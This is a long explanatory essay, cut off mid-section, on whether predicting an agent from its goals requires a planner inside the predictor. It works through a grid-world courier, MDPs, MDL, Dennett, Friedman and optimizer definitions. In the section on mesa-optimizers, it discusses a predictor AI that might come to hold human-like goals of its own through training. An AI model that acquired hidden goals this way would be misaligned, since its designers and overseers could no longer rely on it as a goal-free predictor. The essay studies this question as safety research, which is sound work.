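# Does predicting someone from their goals require running a planner inside the model?

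## Two ways to predict what someone will do

Two kinds of model can predict what a person, an animal or a machine will do. A goal-plus-rationality model (a "goal model") assigns the actor a goal, some beliefs and a degree of rationality, then derives the actions that such an agent would take. A policy model maps each situation to a predicted action without deriving that action from a goal when it runs. Goal models can be very short, but deriving actions from a goal looks much like planning, which raises the question of whether a short model of a person has a planner inside it.

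For example, a courier might be crossing a town laid out as a 32-by-32 grid, where buildings block some squares. The courier knows the town and heads for a destination, moving north, south, east or west one step at a time. An observer has the map, knows the courier's position and destination, and has to predict the next move.

In the observer's goal model, the courier takes a shortest route to the destination. To predict the next move, the observer has to work out from the map which of the open moves begins a shortest route. The policy model takes slightly longer to state: the courier moves toward the destination and, when a building is in the way, follows its wall, keeping it on the right, until the way is clear. "Toward" means the compass direction in which the destination is farther away, so a courier whose destination is nine squares east and two north tries to go east. To apply this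 rule, the observer only has to check the neighbouring squares and the direction of the destination.

Roboticists know this rule well. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) surveys methods for small robots that have only the relative position of their target and react to obstacles on contact. In the simplest method, which its inventors Lumelsky and Stepanov called the "common sense algorithm", the robot heads for the target whenever it can and follows the obstacle's edge when it cannot. Lumelsky and Stepanov also pointed out that on some maps the robot never reaches the target.

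To see why, suppose a yard is open only on its west side and the destination lies beyond its east wall. Under the rule, the courier enters the yard, walks east to the wall, and follows it north into the corner. There, the courier can only follow the wall west. After one step west, the way east is clear again, so the courier returns to the corner and repeats these two steps forever. The goal model predicts that the courier walks round the yard without entering it.

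Repairs exist, but they have drawbacks. One variant in the survey by McGuire and colleagues stores how far the target was when the robot last hit an obstacle, and uses that distance to decide when to leave the wall. Another, Bug1, circles the whole obstacle, then leaves from the point nearest the target. Its path is never longer than the straight-line distance plus one and a half times the total perimeter of the obstacles it meets. The classic route-finding methods, Dijkstra's algorithm and A*, find a quickest path but need the entire map in advance.

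### The courier's problem in formal terms

The standard mathematical description of a problem like the courier's is the Markov decision process. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step. Here the state is the courier's current square, so there are at most 1,024 states. The actions are the open moves, and each move always takes the courier to the intended square.

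The reward represents the goal. Each move earns the courier −1 until arrival and 0 afterwards. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the same scheme for a robot escaping from a maze, since losing a point at every step gives the robot a reason to get out quickly. The whole approach assumes what the chapter calls the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. If the courier remembers the last wall, that memory is part of the state.

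A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for every action. The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the total reward to expect from that state onward if the agent follows the policy. Values obey the Bellman equation. With a standing for the action π(s), and the sum running over all possible next states s′, it reads:

Vπ(s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Vπ(s′) ]

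The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. For the courier it is 1, so the value of a square is the reward for the next move plus the value of the square where that move ends.

An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected sum of rewards, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it. Its values, written V(s) without the π, satisfy a second version of the equation, in which the best action replaces the policy's action:

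V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

For the courier, the destination has value 0, and every other square has the value of its best neighbour minus 1. V(s) is therefore the negative of the number of moves on a shortest route from s. The quantity inside the maximum is written Q(s, a), and it is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards.

The planning problem is to find the actions that best achieve a given goal, given the available actions and their effects. The Bellman equation states a condition that the right values must meet, but not how to find them. An optimal policy is still a policy, so if the observer wrote the best move on every square of the map, the result would be a policy model, even though it would predict exactly what the goal model predicts. The two kinds of model differ in how they arrive at a prediction.

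### Degrees of rationality

Real couriers make mistakes, and a model that gives every mistake a probability of zero fails at the first one. The usual remedy makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a))

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) calls the result a Boltzmann policy. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the "rationality constant". At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach the optimum.

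Suppose the destination lies four squares due east. A building covers the square immediately to the courier's east and the two squares south of that one. The shortest route goes one square north, four east and one south, six moves in all, so Q for north is −6. A first step south or west wastes a move and needs another to undo it, so Q for each of those is −8. East is blocked. At β = 1 the three weights stand in the ratio 1 to 0.135 to 0.135, since exp(−2) is about 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities, here for four values of β:

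| β | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The policy model also predicts north here, because the courier meets the wall head-on and turns to keep it on the right. If the building extended north instead of south, the goal model would predict south, the shorter way round, but the policy model would still predict north.

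The value of β depends on the unit of reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves each probability unchanged. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), where each step had a reward of about −1, the model best matched people's judgments about moving figures in small mazes at β = 2 in one experiment and β = 5 in another, where the figures' paths were less erratic. The modeller must also choose which values to put into the formula. The table uses optimal values, which assume that the courier may make a mistake now but will act perfectly afterwards. The 2007 paper uses the values of the noisy policy itself, so the agent allows for its own future mistakes.

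The formula is convenient, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it is only one plausible account of noisy choice. Marketing researchers often use another, in which a person picks the best option after random errors have shifted the value of each. The same paper argues for richer models of limited rationality when the aim is to learn what people value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a machine infers goals from behaviour. For example, an observer who assumes a careless courier is careful will treat every mistake as a clue to the destination.

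### Description length and prediction loss

So far nothing decides which model the observer ought to prefer. One widely used answer is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It treats learning as data compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the simplest version: choose the hypothesis H that minimises the sum

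L(H) + L(D | H)

The first term is the description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down. The second is the prediction loss, the number of extra bits needed to record the data D given the model. It equals −log₂ P(D | H), so the loss is zero when the model is certain and right. At β = 1 the goal model gave north a probability of 79%. The loss is about 0.35 bits if the courier goes north and about 3.2 bits if the courier goes south. Guessing evenly among the three open moves gives a loss of 1.6 bits every time.

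A learner can usually lower one term by raising the other. Grünwald illustrates this with curve fitting. Some polynomial passes exactly through any set of points with distinct x-values, but it needs so many coefficients that it saves no space, and it tends to miss the next points badly. The courier's equivalent is a lookup table that stores the right move for every square. At two bits per move, the table takes 2,048 bits and works for only one destination. The goal model needs a fixed program that finds shortest routes, plus 10 bits to specify which of the 1,024 squares is the destination.

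The wall-following rule shows the trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose the observer gives the rule's predicted move a probability of 90% and splits the rest among the other three moves. Recording the actual move then takes 0.15 bits if the prediction is correct and 4.9 bits if it is wrong. If an extra clause about dead-end yards takes 60 bits to write and saves about 4.75 bits for each error it corrects, adding it reduces the total number of bits from the thirteenth correction onward. An observer should therefore leave the clause out after watching the courier for an afternoon, but should probably include it after watching for a year.

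Description length depends on the language the observer writes the model in. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant, no matter how long the data is. With little data, that constant can determine which model has the shorter description.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared the two kinds of model in a setting close to the courier's. A triangle moves in four directions on a walled grid that holds four coloured balloons. The "device" description is a policy model that predicts the next move from the last move and the kind of cell in front, which makes 24 possible contexts. The "agent" description is a goal model, which assumes that the triangle's goal is one of the balloons and that it takes a best move toward it except for occasional errors. To score the agent description,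 they first had to solve the Markov decision process for each balloon. Each description's score averages over all the models of its kind, which Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, consider a legitimate way to penalize a family of models for its flexibility.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description had a loss of 18.0 nats and the agent description 37.5 (lower is better, and a nat is about 1.44 bits). When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description did better, with a loss of 11.3 against 18.2. It also did better, with 72.0 against 83.5, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. So neither kind of model is better in every case, and a goal model can still be the better predictor when the behaviour is quite inefficient.

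Orseau and colleagues also discuss cases that the philosopher Daniel Dennett used to explain the "intentional stance", his name for treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A strong Go-playing network is a clear case for the stance, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers that describes its mechanism. But anyone who uses the shorter description to predict the network's next move still has to work out which moves win.

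The two-part sum does not count that work. A model that answers at once and a model that computes for a week get the same total if they are equally long and equally accurate. Other weightings, known as speed priors, also penalize longer running times.

### Why the question is asked

The question matters in practice because some researchers want to build AI systems that explain and predict the world without being agents themselves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed one such system, called Scientist AI. They hold that a system can model agents such as humans without being an agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes.

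A system of this kind learns from data that people produced, so its theories will contain models of people. The 2025 proposal gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and are short, with the weight falling exponentially for each added bit of length. When a goal is the shortest good explanation of what someone did, this weighting favours a goal model. Running that model may involve search: generating candidate actions, scoring them against an objective and returning the best. Researchers call a part of a model that searches this way at run time an internal optimizer, or a mesa-optimizer if training produced it. The designers of a predictor meant to have no goals of its own want to know whether its models of people contain internal optimizers.

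## The argument that predicting from goals means planning

The case for expecting internal optimizers in such models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Knowing a person's goal does not help an observer predict the person's actions until the observer works out what serves the goal.
2. Working that out correctly across many situations means solving the person's planning problem.
3. A short model can solve that problem only by searching when it runs.
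4. So a short goal model contains an internal optimizer.

In the courier's town, the right move depends on the courier's current square as well as the destination, since a courier with the same destination should step north from one square and east from another. With 1,024 squares and 1,024 destinations, an observer who can name the right move in every case has solved about a million small problems. A table of the answers, at two bits each, would take about 2.1 million bits. A route-finding program of 300 characters takes 2,400 bits and gives equally good answers, but it has to explore the map and compare routes each time it runs.

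Premise 2 depends on the word "correctly" and premise 3 on the word "only". The conclusion does not follow if the observer can tolerate some wrong answers, or if another short program gives the right answers without comparing routes. The conclusion is also only about the observer's model, so it does not show whether the courier plans.

### Dennett's chess computer

The first two premises go back at least to the early 1970s. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. A player who knows the program can follow its instructions step by step, which Dennett calls the design stance. A player who knows the hardware could in principle use the laws of physics to trace each input through the machine to the typed reply, which is the physical stance. By 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for either method to be practical.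 The player's best hope was the intentional stance, which meant assuming that the computer was well designed to win at chess and then looking for the best move in its position.

In Dennett's example, a person playing chess against a computer predicts its moves by ascribing goals, constraints and information to it. The goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information covers the pieces on the board and may include the person's own weaknesses, such as an inability to see four moves ahead. The person can predict a move only by working out the most rational thing to do given all of this, which is the computer's own planning problem. Dennett leaves aside whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, because calling them something else would not change the calculation.

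Dennett also explains how such predictions fail. The opponent may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, several moves may be equally good, or the program may have flaws. The opponent may also be worse than the computer at finding good moves. If predicting chess players required only knowledge about them, separate from skill at chess, a weak player with enough of that knowledge could predict a strong one. With his method, the predictor's own skill at chess limits how accurate the predictions are. Chess programs now play far better than any human, so a person who uses the method against one will often fail to predict its move in a difficult position. Another program of similar strength will predict it more often.

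Dennett also gives a simpler example, in which a mouse sees a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without having studied mice in mazes. Premise 2 is true here, but the prediction requires almost no planning because the mouse has only two options and one is obviously better. How much planning a goal model has to do depends on how hard the agent's problem is, so a model that covers only easy choices may contain very little planning.

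People also make bad choices. On Dennett's account, when a prediction fails we first suppose that the person had not heard or did not know something, or wanted something else, and only then question their rationality. In extreme cases we give up on reasons and rely on patterns in how that individual responds. This fallback is a policy model, and it needs a lot of evidence about the person because it does not derive their actions from a goal.

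The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks the assumption of rationality does more harm than this suggests. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), he criticises Dennett's "infatuation with idealized rationality" and proposes a version of the theory without it. If Stich is right, premise 2 is too strong. A model that finds the best move in every position is a poor model of a beginner who takes any piece on offer, and the beginner's rule is much easier to compute than the best move.

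### Predicting only the outcome

Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can still predict that a grandmaster will beat a club player. The Elo rating system, which chess federations use, even puts a number on it. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a grandmaster rated 2,600 and a club player rated 1,800, the expected score is 0.99. The calculation involves no chess at all. It relies on the players' past results, which show how good each of them is at getting what they want, together with the assumption that both want to win.

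In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a human and a Martian competing at prediction. They overhear a woman on the telephone and learn that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian knows physics but has no notion of beliefs or desires, so it can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn the car will take. The human never considers the route. The prediction holds for many different routes, because the husband will find another road if one is closed.

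Premise 1 is therefore true of actions but not of outcomes. An observer who knows someone's goal and has evidence of their competence can predict that they will achieve it without knowing how. For example, the observer can predict that the courier will reach the destination if some open route leads there, without knowing which route the courier will take.

Predicting when the courier will arrive is harder. A destination nine squares east and two north is at least eleven moves away, but buildings may make the route longer. The exact minimum is the length of the shortest route, and an observer who could give that length for every square could find the best next move by comparing the neighbouring squares. Answering a precise enough question about an outcome can therefore amount to solving the whole planning problem.

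Predicting the outcome also does little to help a model predict each action. Suppose a grandmaster has about 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns. Guessing evenly among them gives a prediction loss of about 4.9 bits per move, or 196 bits for the game. Being sure that the grandmaster will win lowers this loss only if the observer can tell which moves lead to a win, and finding those moves is the problem the observer hoped to avoid. The same problem applies to a system that learns from games, conversations or documents and has to predict them move by move or word by word.

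### How people predict each other

Since the 1980s, philosophers of mind have debated a claim close to premise 2 while trying to explain how people predict one another. According to simulation theorists, the predictor works through the other person's problem as if it were their own. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a version of this theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman defended another in 1989. In Goldman's version, the predictor feeds pretended beliefs and desires into their own decision-making process, then attributes the resulting decision to the other person instead of acting on it. If this is how people predict others, they use their own planning to predict someone who plans.

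Theory theorists hold that the predictor applies a body of knowledge about minds, much of it unconscious, much as an engineer applies knowledge of materials. This knowledge might include the generalisation that people who want something, and believe an action will get it, tend to take that action. Stich and Shaun Nichols defended this view in 1992 with an argument from mistakes. If predictors ran the same decision process as the people they predict, their predictions should reproduce its quirks, including ones the predictors have never heard of.

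People often fail to predict what others will do. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When Langer later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. Stich and Nichols pointed out that people who hear about the set-up do not expect such a gap. Their mistake is easy to explain if they predict from a theory of minds that omits this quirk, but harder to explain if they are running the process that produces it.

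Heal replied by narrowing the claim. She called thinking about the same subject matter as another person "co-cognition", and argued that this is how we work out what someone will conclude when they reason about it. To predict what a careful person will get for 34 times 27, we multiply 34 by 27. It helps to know that careful people usually multiply correctly, but we still have to work out the answer, 918. Becoming attached to a lottery ticket is not reasoning about a subject, so her claim does not require that we can predict it by co-cognition.

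Heal also doubted that a theory could replace the predictor's own reasoning, because almost any fact can turn out to matter to a question. A theory of how engineers reason about bridges would need to include what engineers know about bridges, and a theory of how people reason in general would need to include nearly everything. Nobody has a theory like that, but people can already think about bridges and much else, and they can use that ability to predict others who are doing the same. Her argument supports premise 2 for competent reasoning, but not where habit or bias determines what a person does.

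Theory theory does not necessarily contradict premise 2 either. A predictor who knows that people do what best serves their goals still has to work out which action that is in each case. Nichols and Stich came to accept a mixed account. In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, the predictor uses knowledge about minds to identify the other person's goal, then works out how to achieve it with the same planning system they use for their own goals. The version of theory theory that would undermine the premise is a policy model, a collection of generalisations that go straight from situations to actions, such as "drivers stop at red lights".

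So the two camps disagree mainly about where the planning ability comes from, and less about whether predicting a planner requires it. Their evidence concerns human brains, which evolved to make decisions and so already had a planner that could be used for prediction. A computer program that only predicts might not start with one.

### From people to programs

Premise 3 turns the argument into one about programs. It appears in pieces in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". One piece concerns program length. Suppose the task is to output a path through one particular maze. If the maze is long and complicated, listing every turn takes many bits, whereas a general program for finding paths is fairly short. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce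 one that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

A stored route takes two bits per move, so a 2,400-bit path-finder is shorter only if the route has more than 1,200 moves. The courier's town has 1,024 squares, so no shortest route in it is that long. The stored route is therefore the shorter model for a single trip, but the path-finder is shorter once the observer has to predict enough different trips.

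Hubinger and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of why variety favours search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut a set of candidate policies in half. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Giving the learned program the ability to do x bits of optimization when it runs costs f(x) bits of training. Training spreads what is left over the N situations, while the program can apply all x bits to whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

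(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training favours the x that makes this total largest. As an example, suppose that each bit of run-time optimization costs 100 bits of training, so that f(x) = 100x. The total is then P/N + x(1 − 100/N). With fewer than 100 situations, every bit of run-time optimization lowers the total, and training does better to prepare each response in advance. With more than 100, it does better to build something that searches.

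Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that no two situations share a policy. The wall-following courier violates this assumption because one short rule covers every square and destination, although it sometimes fails. When many situations share a rule, improving it during training can improve performance in all of them, so searching has less of an advantage. The model supports premise 3 only where such rules are missing or too inaccurate.

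In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea to models of people. Humans often act as optimizers, so reasoning about them will probably involve reasoning about optimization. The authors suggest that to predict what people do, a system might even have to run something like human judgment inside itself, including motives of its own that favour one choice over the rest. They add that even when a task doesn't mention people, a model of people can help to predict training data that people produced.

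That paragraph covers two possibilities that are easy to confuse. The first is that the predictor represents a person, works out what would serve that person's goals, and uses the result as information. The second is that the predictor has itself become a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that turned out to be a good way to match human output. The four-step argument supports only the first. It would take separate arguments to establish whether the first tends to turn into the second, or whether the predictor could use its planning ability for other purposes.

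A predictor could in theory simulate a person's brain in physical detail, but this would take too much computation in practice. If it still predicts the person's plans well, a natural explanation is that it has inferred what the person wants and is planning toward the same goal. But it may instead have learned a rough model of how the person thinks. Forecasters predict the weather with approximate models, without tracking every molecule, and much of what people do is predictable from far less than a full model of their brains.

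The more plausible explanation depends largely on how long the person thinks. A person can recognise a face in a tenth of a second but can hardly plan anything in that time, and a network can learn such quick responses directly from examples. A mathematician who spends two weeks on a proof keeps deciding what to think about next, such as which special case to try, how to split the problem, or when to abandon an approach. To predict the finished proof, a predictor has to find it. If it splits the problem into unhelpful pieces, it will run out of computing time before it succeeds. It therefore has to choose its steps about as well as the mathematician does, though they need not be the same steps. For an answer that takes the person a minute, it is much less clear which explanation is more plausible.

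Training can produce the ability to plan because planning improves the predictions, even if the designers neither build a planner nor understand one. The lack of a planning module in a system's design is therefore weak evidence that the trained system does not plan.

### When only the predictor optimizes

Economists have long used goal models for things that do no planning. In his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", Milton Friedman suggests that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one deliberately sought as much sunlight as it could get, given the positions of its neighbours, and as if it knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. The hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the sunny side of the tree. Although no leaf calculates anything, whoever derives the prediction has to work out which arrangement catches the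 most light.

Friedman's other example is an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best paths of the balls, could judge angles accurately by eye and could calculate very quickly. Friedman did not think that experts do this, but he argued that they would not be experts unless they somehow reached nearly the same result. Here too, the predictor may need mathematics that the player does not know. Friedman was defending the assumption that firms act as if they maximised profits, and he thought economists should judge it by its predictions, regardless of how managers think.

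So a goal model can contain much more optimization than the thing it describes. Stich draws the same distinction when he explains Dennett's view, using two robots that Dennett invented. Ruth's internal processes closely model those of a woman called Mary, while Sally produces the same actions by a quite different computational method. Mary's beliefs and desires predict all three equally well. Predicting something successfully with a goal model therefore does not show that it plans.

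By the same reasoning, good predictions do not show that the predictor plans. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap is effective at keeping water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. A predictor that always names the courier's best move might compare routes, or it might read the move from a table that an earlier search filled in. Step 4 is a claim about which of these happens when the model runs.

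Friedman's tree is a reason for caution about that claim. An observer could predict where the leaves will be by finding the arrangement that maximises sunlight, or by using the rule that leaves grow more densely where more light falls. The rule is at least as short, makes the same prediction about the sunny side, and requires no maximising.

The strongest objection to premise 2 is that a predictor has to match what people actually do. That often depends on habits, rules of thumb and mistakes, so the predictor may never need to solve people's planning problems correctly. The strongest objection to premise 3 is that a short program can sometimes give the right action without searching for it. Hubinger and colleagues note, for example, that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

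## Solving a planning problem without searching

Several methods can solve the same planning problem and give identical answers, although premise 3 says that a short model can solve a person's planning problem only by searching when it runs. Some of these methods do most of their computation before the first prediction, and a few never compare candidate plans.

### Measuring every distance once

In the courier's town, the observer can start from the destination instead of the courier. The observer writes 0 on the destination, 1 on every open square next to it, 2 on every unnumbered open square next to a 1, and so on until every reachable square has a number. This is breadth-first search, and each number is the length of a shortest route from that square to the destination. With at most 1,024 squares and four neighbours each, the search takes at most 4,096 checks.

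To predict a move, the observer compares the numbers on the neighbouring squares and picks the lowest. In the earlier example, where a building stood between the courier and a destination four squares east, the numbers are 5 to the north and 7 to the south and west, so the observer predicts north. The observer can also use the numbers to calculate the Q values needed to model an error-prone courier, since Q for a move is −1 minus the number on the square it leads to. On a 40-move trip, the first prediction requires up to 4,096 checks and the other 39 require at most four each.

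Breadth-first search finds the length of the shortest route without listing whole routes. If the town had no buildings, there would be about 465 quadrillion shortest routes between opposite corners, each 62 moves long, and the search would find that length by numbering 1,024 squares. It does not need to list the routes because the best way onward from a square does not depend on how the courier got there.

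Comparing four neighbours is still strictly a search, but a very small one, because choosing one move out of four takes two bits of optimization.

### Three definitions of an internal optimizer

Whether a model that works this way contains an internal optimizer depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Planning algorithms meet this definition.

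On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition concerns a system's mechanism rather than its behaviour. Suppose a model trains on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. A model that heads for the exit and a model that heads for the arrow behave identically in training, but they go to different places in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. The 2019 paper concedes that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. It also leaves open whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent objective, and whether search is enough.

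In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski suggests that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try any candidate and learn how good it is, and only its final choice counts. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one run, where every action counts and changes what it can do next. Demski suspects that missiles steer by formulas, without search, though they may track the target's position. A chess program is a controller in that every move counts in the game, but it chooses each move by selection.

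Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimization, which Demski considers too narrow. Demski also suggests that the distinction may be between ways of analysing objects rather than between kinds of object. For example, someone can study the same chess program as a player in a real game or as a procedure that examines possible moves.

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (John Wentworth, 2022) proposes a third definition, in which a search process is any part of a system that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that achieves it. The rest of the system must interact with that part only by passing it goals and receiving plans. Wentworth considers listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences to be only "brute-force search". He intends the definition to describe internal structure, so showing that a system behaves as if it had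 such a part is not enough. One commenter replied that a system could mix planning with modelling the world so thoroughly that nobody could find a separate planner in its code, and still arrive at the same plans.

The three definitions give these verdicts on some hard cases:

| Case | Searches by an explicit objective | Selects among candidates | Takes many goals and returns plans |
|---|---|---|---|
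| Lookup table | No | No | Only if it covers many goals |
| Breadth-first search | Yes | Yes, among partial routes | Yes |
| Value iteration | Yes | Yes, among single moves | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No, it is a controller | No |
| Network that turns a goal into an action in one pass | Depends on what its layers do | Depends on what its layers do | Yes, if it handles many goals |

Value iteration is a standard way to solve the Bellman equation. For the courier, it starts with a value of 0 on every square. It then sweeps through the town repeatedly, each time replacing every square's value, except the destination's, with the highest neighbouring value minus 1. After k sweeps, every square within k moves of the destination has the right value. The method compares moves by an explicit reward, but it never proposes a route.

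The 2.1-million-bit lookup table, which lists every move for every destination, is a somewhat awkward case for Wentworth's definition. It takes in a goal and returns the right move, but only by reading out a stored answer. A thermostat often stores its target temperature explicitly, but it doesn't evaluate alternatives and accepts only temperatures as goals.

The network is the hardest case, because a network that produces its answer in one pass may still be searching. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search into how it calculates Q-values. A network with 40 layers could also do one sweep of value iteration per layer, and so find the best move from any square within 40 moves of the destination. Another network might have memorized the same answers. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of network ordinary training produces.

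The definition also affects how much the four-step argument proves. On Wentworth's definition, premise 3 is close to true by definition, since a short model that gives the right moves for many destinations takes in goals and returns plans. But the conclusion leaves open whether the model compares any alternatives. On the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, the conclusion is more informative, but premise 3 could be false. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that nobody yet knows what "search" covers, because search algorithms are more varied than the usual examples suggest.

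### The quickest path for light

In physics, a goal-like description and a local rule can make the same prediction. According to Fermat's principle, light travels between two points by the quickest path. (More precisely, it takes a path whose travel time hardly changes if the path shifts slightly. In simple cases, such as light entering a pool, that path is the quickest.) Light travels about 1.33 times faster in air than in water, so the quickest path into a pool bends at the surface.

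Suppose a lamp hangs one metre above a pool, and its light has to reach a point one metre below the surface and 1.63 metres to the side. A model based on Fermat's principle can try different crossing points on the surface and compute the travel time for each. Light takes as long to travel through one metre of water as through 1.33 metres of air, so the straight path takes as long as 3.01 metres of air. A path that enters the water one metre to the side of the lamp takes as long as 2.99 metres of air, and no other crossing point is noticeably faster.

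Snell's law gives the same path without any comparison. With both angles measured from the perpendicular to the surface, and v standing for the speed of light in each material, it reads:

sin θ₁ / v₁ = sin θ₂ / v₂

The quickest path meets the surface at 45 degrees. The sine of 45 degrees is 0.707, and dividing it by 1.33 gives 0.532, the sine of about 32 degrees. The ray therefore continues through the water at about 32 degrees.

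The law follows from Fermat's principle by calculus. If the lamp is at height h, the target at depth d and horizontal distance L, and the light crosses the surface at distance x from the lamp's side, the travel time is

T(x) = √(h² + x²) / v₁ + √(d² + (L − x)²) / v₂

At the quickest crossing point, the derivative of T is zero, and that condition is Snell's law. Deriving this formula, which is short enough to memorise, solves the minimization once for every lamp and pool.

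However, Fermat's principle requires both ends of the path, while Snell's law requires the direction in which the ray is already travelling. An observer who sees the ray hit the water can predict the rest of its path in one step. An observer who knows only the two end points must first solve an equation for the angle at which the ray leaves the lamp, perhaps by trying different angles. The local rule works for the ray because its direction gives enough information about where it is going, but an observer can't infer the courier's destination from its current square and so needs the distance numbers as well.

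Snell's law is short and exact for a ray already on its way, and using it involves no search. The word "only" in premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general claim about short models, though people's planning problems rarely reduce to a formula like this.

### Direct and amortized optimization

When no such formula exists, a model can still do its planning in advance. Beren Millidge describes the choice in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out its answer afresh in each situation x, by finding the action a with the highest score U:

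a*(x) = argmax over a of U(x, a)

An amortized optimizer learns from a collection of situations x₁, x₂, … and good actions a₁, a₂, … for them. Training adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until its outputs are as close as possible to those actions:

φ* = argmin over φ of Σ loss( f(xᵢ; φ), aᵢ )

After training, the model only has to evaluate f(x; φ*) in a new situation. This is called amortization, a term from accounting, because the computation used in training is spread over many later answers that each take little computation.

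A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, and it finds better moves with more computation. According to Millidge, an amortized player would need to train on millions of games, and more computation would make it a better copy of the solutions in its data. Copying is a drawback for a chess player but often an advantage for a predictor, because predicting how beginners play, for example, includes predicting their blunders. In unfamiliar situations, an amortized predictor's answers depend on how well f generalizes, and Millidge expects any learned function to fail far enough from its training data.

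Many systems combine search with learned responses. In the Go program AlphaGo, a learned policy suggests which moves to examine, and learned values replace parts of the search. Millidge also cites work in cognitive science suggesting that people act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when the task is new and they have the energy. A good model of a person might therefore need to run a planner to predict some of that person's decisions but not others.

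Training may still produce a direct optimizer inside an amortized model, though Millidge thought in 2022 that this would be difficult in networks that perform a fixed number of steps for each output. That limit matters less for a model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back, because it can spread a search over many outputs.

Amortization alone does not refute premise 3, because the premise is about short models and stored answers take up space. At 10 bits each, the stored distances for a single destination take more than four times as many bits as the route-finding program. The same trade-off applies to trained networks. A training program might be much shorter than the finished weights, but anyone who starts from the program has to repeat the training before making a prediction.

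### Successor features

A table of distances serves only one destination. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to store results that apply to many goals. It describes each step by a list of features φ, and a goal by a list of weights w that give the value of each feature. The reward for a step is the inner product φ · w, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

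For each policy π that the model has already learned, it stores the successor features ψ(s, a). These are the totals of each feature to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, with later steps discounted. The value of that action under any new goal is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

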